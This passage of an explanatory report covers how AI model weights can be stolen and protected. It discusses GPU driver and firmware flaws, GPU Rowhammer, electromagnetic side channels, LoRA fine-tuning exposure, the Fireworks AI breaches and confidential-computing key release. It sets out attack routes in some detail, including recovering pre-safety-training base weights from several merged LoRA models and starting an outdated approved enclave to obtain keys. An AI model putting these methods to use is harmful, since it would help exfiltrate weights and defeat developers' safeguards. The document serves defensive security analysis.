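*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more general weakness. The driver and the GPU exchange messages through an area of host memory, and in dozens of places the driver uses what the GPU wrote without checking it. Someone who controls the GPU can therefore attack the host's operating system through the driver. The usual defence against a rogue device is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of host memory the device can access, but it doesn't stop this attack because the driver has to let the GPU write to the message area. The attack worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 and did not depend on the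 GPU model.

The best-known recent flaw in a management controller is CVE-2024-54085, in software from the company AMI that several server makers build into their products. The security company Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, and it has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Anyone who could reach the controller's remote interface could bypass the login, then restart the server, install altered firmware or permanently damage the machine. On June 25, 2025, it became the first management-controller flaw that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of flaws attackers are known to exploit.

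Because the controller doesn't hold the weights, a thief who took it over would still have to change the server's software. That normally requires a restart, which an alert operator could notice. Operators can also keep these controllers on a separate management network, out of reach of ordinary traffic.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker's changes to a server's boot firmware survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new hard drive, so the attacker can stay on the server for a long time. They consider these attacks feasible for someone who has broken into the management controller or has full access through a "bare metal" rental, which provides a whole machine without a hypervisor. A developer that rents such a server could therefore inherit firmware that an earlier customer changed, unless the operator checks or reinstalls the firmware between customers.

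Network cards and switches also run firmware. If that firmware were altered, a card could copy any memory that the inference engine has opened to remote access, and a switch could copy the traffic it forwards.

### Signed firmware and measured boot

To prevent tampering, manufacturers digitally sign each firmware version with a private key, and the device checks the signature before running the firmware. Gu and colleagues traced this process in Nvidia's H100, where several small processors start one after another. Permanent code in the chip checks the first processor's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it as well. The first processor then checks the firmware of the next, which manages the GPU's memory and other resources.

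That second piece of firmware comes with the driver, so a developer who installs a new driver in a rented virtual machine also updates part of the GPU's firmware. The operator can still install a different version of the firmware stored on the card, but the signature check should reject anything Nvidia hasn't signed.

A valid signature shows who issued the firmware, but the firmware may still have flaws. An old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it unless the device refuses versions below a set minimum.

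Measured boot records what ran instead of blocking it. Each stage calculates a hash of the next stage's code before starting it. The hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The device keeps these hashes, called measurements, where later software can't rewrite them. An H100's report has room for 64 measurements, and the GPU signs the report with a key derived from a secret in the chip. A checking program then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

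The check covers the software loaded at startup, so it won't reveal an intruder who later exploits a flaw in approved firmware. It also relies heavily on Nvidia, which supplies the approved values, certifies the chip's identity and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. A failed check protects the weights only if someone then withholds them from that server.

### Updating a large fleet

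A fix doesn't protect a server until the operator installs it. To install a driver or firmware update, the operator usually has to stop sending the server new requests, let the current ones finish, restart the server, reload the weights and test it. Few operators can do this to all their servers at once without interrupting the service.

Suppose an operator has to patch 1,000 servers, can spare 50 at a time and needs a day for each batch. The update takes 20 days, and the average server runs the flawed version for 10.5 days after the fix is ready. After a week, 650 servers are still vulnerable. An operator that could spare 200 servers a day would finish in five days. Keeping that much spare capacity is expensive, so the pressure to keep every accelerator busy also slows security updates.

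The fix may have to pass through several companies before it reaches the operator. AMI sent its correction to server makers, which had to build and test versions for their own machines. CISA listed the flaw as exploited 99 days after Eclypsium disclosed it. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attack has fallen sharply since 2018. An operator with several kinds of accelerator has to repeat the work for each, on a different schedule.

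### Recording the PCIe link

Researchers have also copied models by exploiting the hardware. All these experiments used models far smaller than those leading developers serve, and some required access that few attackers could get.

*Hermes Attack* (2020) assumes an attacker who can open the server and attach a recording device to the PCIe link. On three Nvidia GPU platforms, the researchers rebuilt whole image-recognition models from the recorded traffic, and the copies were as accurate as the originals. VGG, one of the designs they tested, has about 140 million weights at full size, so a trillion-weight model is about 7,000 times as large. Jain and colleagues later repeated the attack on a small classifier, using a software simulation of the recording device.

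An attacker would face other obstacles with a large model. In the earlier eight-accelerator example, a device on one link would record only 125 GB of the 1 TB model. To get all of it, the attacker would have to record all eight links in a guarded building while the model was loading. Confidential computing encrypts the links, which would make the recordings useless without the keys.

### What TunnelS showed

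The TunnelS attack is less powerful than Jain and colleagues suggest. The paper they cite for it, *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023), does not show one host copying another's accelerator memory.

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU among several customers and is supposed to isolate their memory completely. Zhang and colleagues found that the customers still shared a small store of recently used memory addresses. Two programs in separate parts of the GPU could pass data at up to 31 kilobits per second by creating and timing delays in that store. The researchers tested this on a commercial cloud.

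This is a covert channel, so it works only if a program on the victim's side is already sending the data. At 31 kilobits per second, sending a terabyte would take about eight years. A large model that occupies whole GPUs doesn't share them with other customers in this way.

Zhang and colleagues also built a tool that copies all of a GPU's memory. The tool uses a modified driver on the GPU's host, so whoever installs the driver must already control that machine. Jain and colleagues used the same technique on Nvidia L40S cards and rebuilt models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours. They assumed the attacker knew the architecture and had at least one correct answer to check against.

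The largest of those models was about a ninetieth of the size of a 1 TB model, and less than a tenth of one accelerator's share of it. Copying 48 GB took only about 45 seconds, so most of the eight hours presumably went into finding the right order for the pieces, which would be harder with a larger model. The L40S also uses GDDR6, a type of memory common in graphics cards, whereas the largest models run on chips with HBM. That difference would matter little to someone who controlled the driver, because the driver manages both kinds of memory.

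### Rowhammer on GPU memory

Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness in memory chips, which store each bit as a tiny electrical charge. Accessing one row of cells very frequently can disturb the charges in the next row and flip a bit there. Earlier GPU attacks used such flips only to make models less accurate.

Lin and colleagues showed that an ordinary program on a GPU can use them to read and change all of that GPU's memory, including other programs' data. The researchers copied language models with about 7 billion weights, roughly 16 GB each, in about a minute and a half per model. They could identify each model's family, but they did not rebuild a working copy. The program could also take control of the whole host through the driver weakness described above.

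The researchers demonstrated the complete attack on one type of card, the RTX A6000, which has GDDR6 memory, with error correction turned off. They found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with error correction off by default. Leaving it off avoids a slowdown of up to 10% and a loss of about 6% of memory. Turning it on makes the attack harder, but attacks on ordinary server memory have sometimes defeated error correction by flipping several bits at once.

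When the paper appeared, nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM. That doesn't prove they are immune, and an Nvidia security notice suggests that several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell.

The attacker's program also has to run on the same GPU as the model. Jain and colleagues note that large models usually have servers to themselves, so an attacker can't just rent space beside one. The attacker would have to break in first and then run the program on every accelerator in the replica. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured, copying one accelerator's 125 GB would then take about 12 minutes.

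Two other teams presented GPU Rowhammer attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in 2026. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* quotes a GDDRHammer co-author claiming "complete compromise of the machine". heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that GDDRHammer does not give the attacker an administrator's command line, while GeForge can if the IOMMU is off. Schneier says the IOMMU is off by default. Lin and colleagues' attack works even with the IOMMU on.

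The companies did not treat the finding as an emergency. Nvidia replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice, and Google paid the researchers $600. Google sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in Chrome, according to heise online.

### Listening from outside

A working chip gives off weak electromagnetic signals that vary with what it is computing. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, from 2022, describes reading a network's layers and their settings with a $3 sensor on the GPU's power cable. The attacker had to know the input size and how many inputs the GPU was processing together. The method worked on networks as large as ResNet101, which has about 45 million weights.

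An attacker can recover a model's architecture without touching the machine. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented in 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues did this with an antenna from several metres away, even through a wall. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports an accuracy of up to 97.6% for the layer structure. The attack reveals the architecture, which a thief also needs, but not the weights.

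*Kraken* (Horvath, 2026) also includes what it calls an exploratory analysis of weight leakage from language models, and it reports detectable radiation from a GPU 100 centimetres away, through glass. Detecting a signal that depends on the weights falls far short of recovering a trillion of them. In a data centre, many chips radiate at once, and each works on a slice of the model for many simultaneous users, which probably makes the signals much harder to separate than in a laboratory.

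### Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips compared

Most of the published research concerns Nvidia, partly because anyone can buy an Nvidia GPU and experiment on it. Nvidia has also published the source code of its Linux kernel driver and some of the tools that check a GPU's measurements. But it keeps its firmware closed, along with the CUDA runtime, the library most AI programs use to access the GPU.

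Gu and colleagues had to work out what the H100's security processors do from patents, talks and the driver's behaviour. These sources conflicted on which processor sets up confidential computing. The researchers also tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's main control area with confidential computing on. Nvidia's protection hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values. Nvidia hasn't fully explained what those 1,042 positions do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them readable is safe.

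Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to study because both companies mainly rent them out inside data centres. A customer can run programs on the chips but can't normally open the server or attach instruments. Some of the software is public, including Google's XLA compiler, which translates models into instructions for the chip, and Amazon's Linux driver for Trainium. Google supplies libtpu, the library that operates its TPUs, without source code. Neither company publishes its chips' firmware.

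The shortage of published attacks on TPUs and Trainium is therefore weak evidence that these chips are safer. Limited access makes it harder for an outside attacker to practise, but it doesn't stop an insider at Google or Amazon.

A developer that rents an Nvidia server depends on Nvidia for the chip and its firmware, on the cloud company for the host, and often on another supplier for the management controller. With TPUs, Google designs the chip, controls its firmware and runs the host. Google can therefore serve Gemini on TPUs without relying on an outside operator, but Anthropic has to trust Google at nearly every layer below its own software when it serves Claude on them. There is little independent research to check Google's claims against.

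## Do fine-tuning and adapter services widen the exposure?

Many businesses want a model that writes in their style or handles their kind of document. AI companies therefore sell fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a customer's examples. Depending on how the provider stores and serves the customised models, a hundred customers may share a few copies of the developer's weights or each need their own.

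### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each customer of a trillion-weight model ends up with a different trillion numbers. In 2021, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a much cheaper method in *LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. For each matrix of weights it customises, the formula is

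W' = W + BA

W is the original matrix from the base model, and W' is the customised one. B is tall and narrow, while A is short and wide. Multiplying them gives a matrix of the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The width of B, which equals the height of A, is called the rank. With an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix and a rank of 16, the count is:

W: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers  
B: 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers  
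A: 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers  
B and A together: 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4% of W

The small size limits what an adapter can change. Whatever the input, A first reduces it to 16 numbers, and B can only build its correction from those. Hu and colleagues found that this was usually enough. On OpenAI's GPT-3, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning in their tests, and the file saved for each customised version shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. (They used a rank of 4 and adapted only some of the matrices.)

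An adapter doesn't work without its base model, and it has far too few parameters to contain a copy of that model. But someone who obtains an adapter for a closed model learns the dimensions of the matrices it attaches to, which are part of the architecture.

### One shared copy or many merged ones

To use a customised matrix, the engine has to multiply it by the input x. It can do this without ever calculating W', because

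W'x = Wx + B(Ax)

The engine multiplies the whole batch by W once, then uses each customer's adapter to add a small correction to that customer's requests. But a batch may need dozens of different adapters, and running many tiny multiplications one after another wastes the accelerator's time.

Two research systems from 2023 made this practical. Punica, by Chen, Ye and colleagues, computes the corrections for many adapters in a single GPU operation. Punica reported 12 times the throughput of existing systems, with about 2 milliseconds of added delay per token. S-LoRA, by Sheng, Cao and colleagues, keeps all the adapters in the host's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests need, letting one GPU serve thousands of adapters. vLLM and SGLang now both support this kind of shared serving.

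The alternative, called merging, is to calculate W' in advance and save the result as an ordinary model. Merging avoids the extra work on each token, but each customer then needs a separate full-sized model, and the operator can't batch one customer's requests with another's. As of 2025, Fireworks AI offered both methods.

The effect on the number of copies depends on how busy each customer is. Suppose 100 customers each have their own version of a model. The table leaves out spare replicas and the small overhead of running the adapters.

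| Traffic from each customer | Full copies with shared serving | Full copies with merged serving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of what one replica can handle | 5 | 100 |
| 2.5 times what one replica can handle | 250 | 300 |

With eight accelerators per replica, the small customers in the first row need 40 accelerators under shared serving and 800 under merged serving. The large customers in the second row would fill hundreds of replicas either way. An operator can save hardware by loading a merged model only when its customer sends a request, but the full copy still sits in storage and crosses the network each time it is loaded.

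An adapter for a trillion-weight model would also take up about 8 GB of memory, assuming it has 0.4% as many weights as the model and uses two bytes for each. A hundred adapters would need 800 GB, more than the roughly 500 GB left over on the eight-chip server in the earlier example. S-LoRA avoids this limit by keeping adapters in host memory, which adds a short wait when a customer's adapter isn't already on the accelerator.

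Shared serving weakens the separation between customers because their prompts and adapters pass through the same engine. An intruder who exploits a flaw in that engine may reach all of them. Data can also go to the wrong customer without an intruder. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) describe a fault in Vertex AI, discovered that September, that sent a limited number of responses to the wrong recipients. It affected streamed responses from some third-party models, but not Gemini. The bulletin doesn't concern adapters, but confusing two customers' adapters would be a similar error.

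With merged serving, each customer can have a separate engine on separate machines. An intruder who breaks into one finds a complete model, but only that customer's data. The developer of a closed model therefore has good reason to prefer shared serving, even though merging would better protect its customers from one another.

When the base model is open, anyone can download it, so the adapter is the only secret part. The adapter is much easier to steal than a full model because it is smaller. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, an 8 GB adapter takes about a minute to copy, while a 1 TB model takes more than two hours.

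Some services also let customers upload adapters they trained elsewhere. Adapters in the pickle format carry the same danger as pickled messages. Safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and their descriptions, avoids this danger. vLLM can load new adapters while running, but its documentation warns against enabling this outside an isolated and trusted environment.

### Why training needs more access than serving

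A serving machine only has to read the weights, so an operator can forbid it to write large files anywhere. A fine-tuning job has to save its results, and it also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model or adapter made partway through so the job can resume after a failure. The machine running the job therefore needs permission to send large weight files to storage, and an intruder who takes over the job may be able to use that permission.

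The amount of checkpoint data depends on the fine-tuning method. With full fine-tuning, every checkpoint of a trillion-weight model is another complete model, which takes up 2 TB at two bytes per weight. Ten checkpoints take up 20 TB, and an engineer may forget to delete them. With LoRA, each checkpoint holds only the adapter and a record of the training process, so ten of them may take up less space than one complete model.

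Full fine-tuning also needs more machines per copy. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes of accelerator memory for each weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which it should change) and 12 for a second, more precise copy of the weight and some running averages. A model with a trillion weights then needs 16 TB, or at least 84 of AMD's 192 GB chips, whereas eight can serve the same model at one byte per weight. LoRA avoids most of this extra memory because it keeps gradients and averages only for the adapter.

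Customers also bring their own data, which often sits in their cloud storage. The fine-tuning company needs keys to that storage to fetch the data. A company that only answers prompts has less need for such keys, since the customer sends it each prompt directly.

Some customers also supply code. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model tries a task many times and a program called a grader, often written by the customer, scores each attempt so that training can favour the better ones. A grader needs only the model's answers, so the service can run it in a sandbox isolated from the weights. Letting customers change the training procedure is riskier, for the same reason that RAND warned against arbitrary loss functions in research.

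Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, took another approach with Tinker, a training service it launched in October 2025. The customer's program runs on the customer's computer and sends instructions such as "calculate the gradients for these examples" or "update the adapter". The company's machines carry them out on shared copies of open models, so customers can design their own training methods without running code on the machines that hold the weights.

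Fine-tuning jobs vary more than serving jobs in size, data format and how they fail, and engineers often have to log in to diagnose the failures. A fine-tuning platform also needs data converters, job schedulers, evaluation tools and checkpoint storage, each with its own credentials.

### What customers can download

Companies that sell closed models don't let customers download the weights. In 2025, customers could fine-tune some of OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's Bedrock, but the company serving the customised model kept it, and the customer could only send it prompts. These companies seldom disclose whether they merge adapters, so outsiders can't tell how many extra copies of the weights their fine-tuning services create.

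Services for open models give customers more access to trained weights because the base model isn't secret. Together AI, a hosting company, lets customers download either the adapter or the merged model, and Tinker lets them download their trained adapters. Fireworks AI's *Own your specialized intelligence* presents ownership as the main selling point of its single platform for training and running open models.

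A closed-model developer could in principle offer a customer only the adapter. The customer couldn't run it without the base model, and it would reveal only a few details of the architecture. A merged model would give the customer a working copy of nearly everything the developer wants to protect.

### Recovering the base model from its customised versions

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that merged models can also reveal the base model's exact weights. The attacker needs the merged weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base with LoRA, but not the base weights or any of the adapters.

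Subtracting one merged matrix from another shows why this is possible:

W'₁ − W'₂ = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂

Subtracting one fine-tuned model's weights from another's cancels out the base and leaves a mixture of two adapters. With only two models, the attacker can't tell which part of the mixture belongs to which adapter, because there are many ways to divide it. With a third, the attacker can compare the first model with each of the other two. Only the first adapter appears in both differences, which helps the attacker isolate B₁A₁ and subtract it from W'₁ to get W.

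Real weights are rounded, which blurs these differences, so the researchers used an iterative method. It starts with a rough guess at the base, such as the average of all the merged models. For each model, it finds the low-rank matrix that best approximates the gap between that model and the guess, then subtracts that matrix from the model. The average of the results becomes the next guess, and repeating these steps brings the guess closer to the true base.

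The researchers recovered the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and Mistral 7B, a language model, almost exactly, using between five and about a dozen customised versions. Both base models were already public, so the researchers could check their results against the originals. The method relies on each version differing from the base by a low-rank matrix, so it doesn't work on models customised by full fine-tuning.

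The attack adds little for an ordinary thief, who can already run a single merged model. It matters more if the developer changed the base model for safety before releasing it. In the Mistral experiment, the customised versions had been trained to behave better, and the attack recovered the weights from before that training. A developer that applied its safety training through LoRA and released several such versions could therefore expose the original weights.

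A service that never releases merged weights isn't exposed to this attack, because the attack needs the values in W' and customers see only answers. Releasing adapters alone is also safe from this attack, because BA doesn't include W. Releasing a merged model together with its adapter would be the worst choice, since subtracting the adapter from the merged weights recovers the base (W = W' − BA).

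### The Fireworks AI breaches

In October 2026, intruders got into Fireworks AI's systems twice. The company serves open models and fine-tunes them for customers, so the breaches are a rare example of how attacks affect both services.

On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It has not explained how the intruder got them. According to the company's first bulletin, as described in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts, included API keys and access tokens that customers had stored as secrets. At that point, Fireworks reported no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

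Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and published a second bulletin on November 9. The intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

"Incomplete" could mean that the intruder got only some of a model's files, which might be useless, or that the models were still in training. A checkpoint from late in training may work nearly as well as the finished model.

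The other intrusion came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines and had a security incident on October 23. The next day, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, the intruder used the cloud company to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised program there, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal reports that tens of thousands of files were involved, according to a person familiar with the matter, and that some contained customer data.

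The Chinese news site DoNews reports that Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since October 25. In its November bulletin, Fireworks said that its inference service keeps no customer data by default and that it had found no evidence that inference traffic, prompts or outputs had leaked.

Fireworks linked the October 6 breach to a criminal group that makes money by "LLMjacking", stealing access to AI models and reselling it. Such a group wants working API keys more than weights, so it may have taken the incomplete models only because it came across them.

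The stolen keys gave access to customers' own systems. On October 7, the day after Fireworks began containing the breach, someone used Fireworks' credentials to read driver's licence data in cloud storage that Uber had set up for the company. Uber's alerts didn't go off, because the credentials were valid. *An update on our recent security incident*, from the coding company Cursor, traces Cursor's breach to an access key it had issued to Fireworks. According to David, the key gave access to stored records from coding agents, and some of those records contained further credentials. The attacker used them to plant a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which Cursor's marketplace distributed for about 11 hours.

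The workplace software company Notion found that the exposed data included chats with its AI assistant. Notion had used Fireworks to run models inside its product and to classify how customers used AI. If the chats came from files stored for the classification work, their exposure would be consistent with Fireworks' statement about inference traffic. David cautions that no public statement confirms a single intrusion caused all three customers' incidents.

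### Serving against development

Fireworks has confirmed that the intruders used staff credentials, the settings of evaluation jobs, and development machines rented from another company. Nothing it has confirmed suggests that they went through its serving machines. Claims Journal attributes the loss of partial model weights to the stolen credentials rather than the development machines, so moving those machines to a better cloud would not by itself have prevented it.

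This supports the earlier argument that research and development systems may be easier to steal from than a locked-down serving fleet. But it comes from only one company, and the NEAR AI intruder broke in through an inference server a few weeks later. Fireworks' assurance about inference traffic also deserves some caution, because in October the company also had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, and a month later investigators had found such evidence.

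Fireworks responded by replacing credentials, removing excess privileges and tightening the connections between its systems. According to DoNews, it also moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection, and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. These measures address how training differs from serving, especially the need to move large files in and out.

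A closed-model developer that offers fine-tuning could give training jobs their own storage and credentials, with no access to the production weights' encryption keys. The jobs would still need a copy of the base model. Deleting data quickly limits how many prompts an intruder can find, but the developer can't delete that copy while the service is running.

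## How does confidential computing protect weights in use?

A developer can encrypt stored weights and restrict its own staff's access, but the cloud company that owns an ordinary rented server can still read the memory where the model runs. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. Following an industry group, Pattern Labs and Anthropic define it as the protection of data in use by computing inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment".

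On current servers, the trusted execution environment (TEE) is often a virtual machine, called a confidential VM. The processor encrypts all of the confidential VM's memory with a key that no software can read. An administrator who copies that memory gets only ciphertext, and the processor destroys the key when the VM shuts down, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

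Attestation lets a developer check remotely that a TEE is real before relying on its isolation. It extends the measured boot described earlier to the whole TEE, with a signed report that covers the TEE's firmware, operating system and programs.

RAND attaches three conditions to the use of TEEs at SL4 and SL5. The TEE must protect against physical attacks, and the key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there. The developer must also finalize, audit and sign the code in advance.

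### How the key reaches the weights

Pattern Labs, which has since renamed itself Irregular, published a reference design with Anthropic in June 2025. In this design, the cloud company's ordinary programs start the TEE and carry all its messages through a single channel. They also copy the encrypted weights into it. The design assumes that an attacker controls these programs, so the decryption key has to pass through hostile hands:

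1. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the TEE, can decrypt it.
2. The hardware signs an attestation report that contains the software's hashes and the temporary public key.
3. The TEE sends the report to the key management service (KMS).
4. The KMS checks the signature and compares the hashes with the developer's approved list.
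5. If everything matches, the KMS encrypts the weights' decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The TEE recovers the decryption key and decrypts the weights in its own memory.

The host carries the reply in step 5 but can't open it. If an attacker put a different public key in the report, the signature would no longer match. Resending an old report wouldn't help either, because only the TEE that made it had the private key needed to open the reply.

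Developers commonly use envelope encryption, which involves two keys. One key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never leaves the KMS, encrypts the first. For each new replica, the KMS then has to decrypt only a short key instead of a terabyte of weights.

### Where the key service runs

Someone who controls the KMS can decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted files without attacking the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the KMS.

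The most convenient place to keep the keys is the cloud company's own KMS, which may already be able to check attestation reports. But this leaves open the attack described earlier, in which a thief uses the developer's stolen administrator account to edit a key policy. Even if the policy allows only an approved TEE to decrypt the weights, the thief can add another authorised user. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, since it runs the service that enforces it. A developer that adopts confidential computing because it distrusts its cloud company therefore gains much less if that company also holds the keys.

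The developer can instead run a KMS on its own machine, perhaps in its own building or with a different cloud company. An intruder in the first cloud account then can't change the key policy. However, the developer has to secure the KMS, its keys and its connection to the TEE, and write the code that checks attestation reports. If that code checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker's altered TEE could pass.

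The last option is to run the KMS inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. It is difficult because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key would be lost at shutdown. One workaround is to keep the TEE running at all times, with the key in its encrypted memory. If the TEE failed, the developer would presumably need another copy of the weights to re-encrypt, and would have to guard that copy too.

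The paper recommends logging every decryption, wherever the KMS runs. For especially risky models, it suggests keeping the KMS offline until a replica needs to start. That would suit a fixed set of servers better than a service that adds and removes replicas all day.

### Checking the code inside

An attestation report identifies the software in a TEE, but it doesn't show that the software is safe. A loader that sent the weights to an outside server would still produce a valid report. Someone therefore has to audit the loader before the developer adds its hash to the approved list. Because the loader contains no secrets, the developer and the cloud company can share its source code or publish it.

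The attestation report contains the hash of the finished image, so the auditor also needs to know that this image came from the audited source. A reproducible build can confirm this, but only if every step is reproducible: compiling the program, putting it in a container image and packaging that image for the TEE. Even a date stamp added during one of these steps would change the hash.

If a reproducible build isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source. They can also make the audit smaller by starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries the loader needs.

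A small loader may rarely change, but the inference engine also has to run where the weights are in plaintext, and engines such as vLLM change often. Each version has a new hash, so an operator that wants the latest speed improvements has to repeat the audit or approve unaudited code.

The developer also has to remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw, let it obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". In their design, a TEE needs the key only when it loads the weights, so replicas already running an old version keep the weights after the developer removes that version from the list. The operator has to shut those replicas down.

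An attacker can inspect a TEE in debug mode while it runs, so the KMS should refuse to release the key to a TEE in that mode.

### Extending the protection to the accelerator

A confidential VM protects the weights in the host's memory, but the model runs on accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend this protection to the accelerators.

An accelerator may have its own TEE features, with isolation, encryption and attestation built into the chip. In the stricter version, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the host passes along encrypted data that it can't read. In the other version, the host also needs a TEE, which decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the accelerator and sends them across. Nvidia's GPUs work this way, so the developer also has to trust the TEE of an Intel or AMD processor.

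If the accelerator has no such features, the operator can attach it to the processor's TEE. The hardware may let only that TEE use the accelerator, for instance by reserving certain processor cores for the purpose. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine can be the TEE, with the accelerator assigned to it, which means trusting the virtual machine's operating system and everything else installed there. In either case the weights cross the PCIe link unencrypted, so someone with a recording device on the link could still copy them, as in the Hermes experiments.

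### Inside a protected Nvidia GPU

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. When an operator turns it on, most of the GPU's memory becomes the "compute protected region". Hardware firewalls block the host from reading that region, and other GPUs can't access it directly either.

The confidential VM and the GPU first agree on a shared secret. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 and its driver derive 44 keys from that secret for different kinds of traffic. The driver encrypts the weights and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted weights, checks them for tampering and decrypts them into its protected region.

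Each encrypted message has a tag that reveals any change to its contents. Both ends also count the messages, so the GPU rejects an old one that an attacker records and sends again. The same methods protect data returning to the confidential VM (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

On Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, the weights in HBM remain unencrypted, so their safety depends on access control. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has used the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside it. The chip's copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first. A program running on the GPU therefore can't simply write plaintext weights into memory the host can read.

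Nvidia's GPU high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds plaintext protected by access control, whereas a confidential VM's ordinary memory holds ciphertext. Access control can work for HBM partly because it is inside the same sealed package as the processor, where it is much harder to tap than a removable memory module. Nvidia's design isn't meant to stop an attacker who opens the package and probes the connections inside.

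Confidential mode also closes some of the indirect access routes described earlier. The baseboard management controller can still read basic information about the card's health but can't reach the customer's data. The GPU turns off its hardware debugging port and the performance counters that engineers use to tune programs. When the confidential VM shuts down, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes the protected memory before anyone else can use it.

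A separate development mode keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters. A developer wouldn't want to release the key to a GPU in that mode, so it matters that attestation covers the GPU's settings as well as its firmware.

### Links between GPUs, from Hopper to Vera Rubin

Large models need many GPUs, but the early software could protect only one GPU per confidential VM. Nvidia has since extended this protection in stages.

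| Generation | Link between processor and GPU | Links between GPUs | Most GPUs in one protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted through bounce buffers | Unencrypted | 8 |
| Blackwell | Encrypted through bounce buffers, or directly with suitable hardware and software | Encrypted | 8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 |

On Hopper, the operator has to give all eight GPUs in a server to the same confidential VM. No other customer can use the links between the GPUs, but someone who tapped them inside the server could read the traffic. During normal serving, that traffic would mostly be intermediate results rather than weights.

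Blackwell closes that gap by encrypting the NVLink connections. Its hardware can also encrypt the PCIe link directly, which removes the need for bounce buffers and the extra copying they cause. According to Gu and colleagues, however, both Hopper and Blackwell still used the buffers as of version 590 of Nvidia's driver, and Linux gained only initial support for direct PCIe encryption in February 2026.

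The limit of eight GPUs matters for the largest models. Kimi K3 needs at least 16 Blackwell B200 GPUs, so a protected replica would have to span two confidential VMs. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that the company's design for confidential containers doesn't cover network traffic between applications. The inference engine would have to set up its own encrypted connection between the two halves of the model.

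Nvidia announced Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, in January 2026. VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale system to extend confidential computing across the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink connections between them. Nvidia now lists it as in full production. A model replica on 16 or 64 GPUs could fit inside one protected group. A service that runs prefill and decode on separate racks would still have to protect the traffic between the racks.

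Nvidia includes GPU memory among the things Rubin protects, but its description doesn't specify whether the contents of HBM are encrypted.

### Closed models on customers' machines

In 2026 Nvidia published a reference architecture for running closed models on computers that the customer controls. Nvidia wants the customer to keep its data in-house without getting a readable copy of the weights.

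The developer delivers encrypted weights and a locked-down software image. The customer or its contractor starts the image on approved hardware. A key service then checks both the processor's TEE and the GPU before it releases the decryption key. If it checked only the processor, a genuine confidential VM could pass the weights to a GPU whose protection is turned off.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among several parties, including these four:

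| Party | What it controls | What it must not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Software image, encrypted weights, rules for releasing the key | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Customer | Who may use the model, what data goes in, what the logs keep | Plaintext weights or keys |
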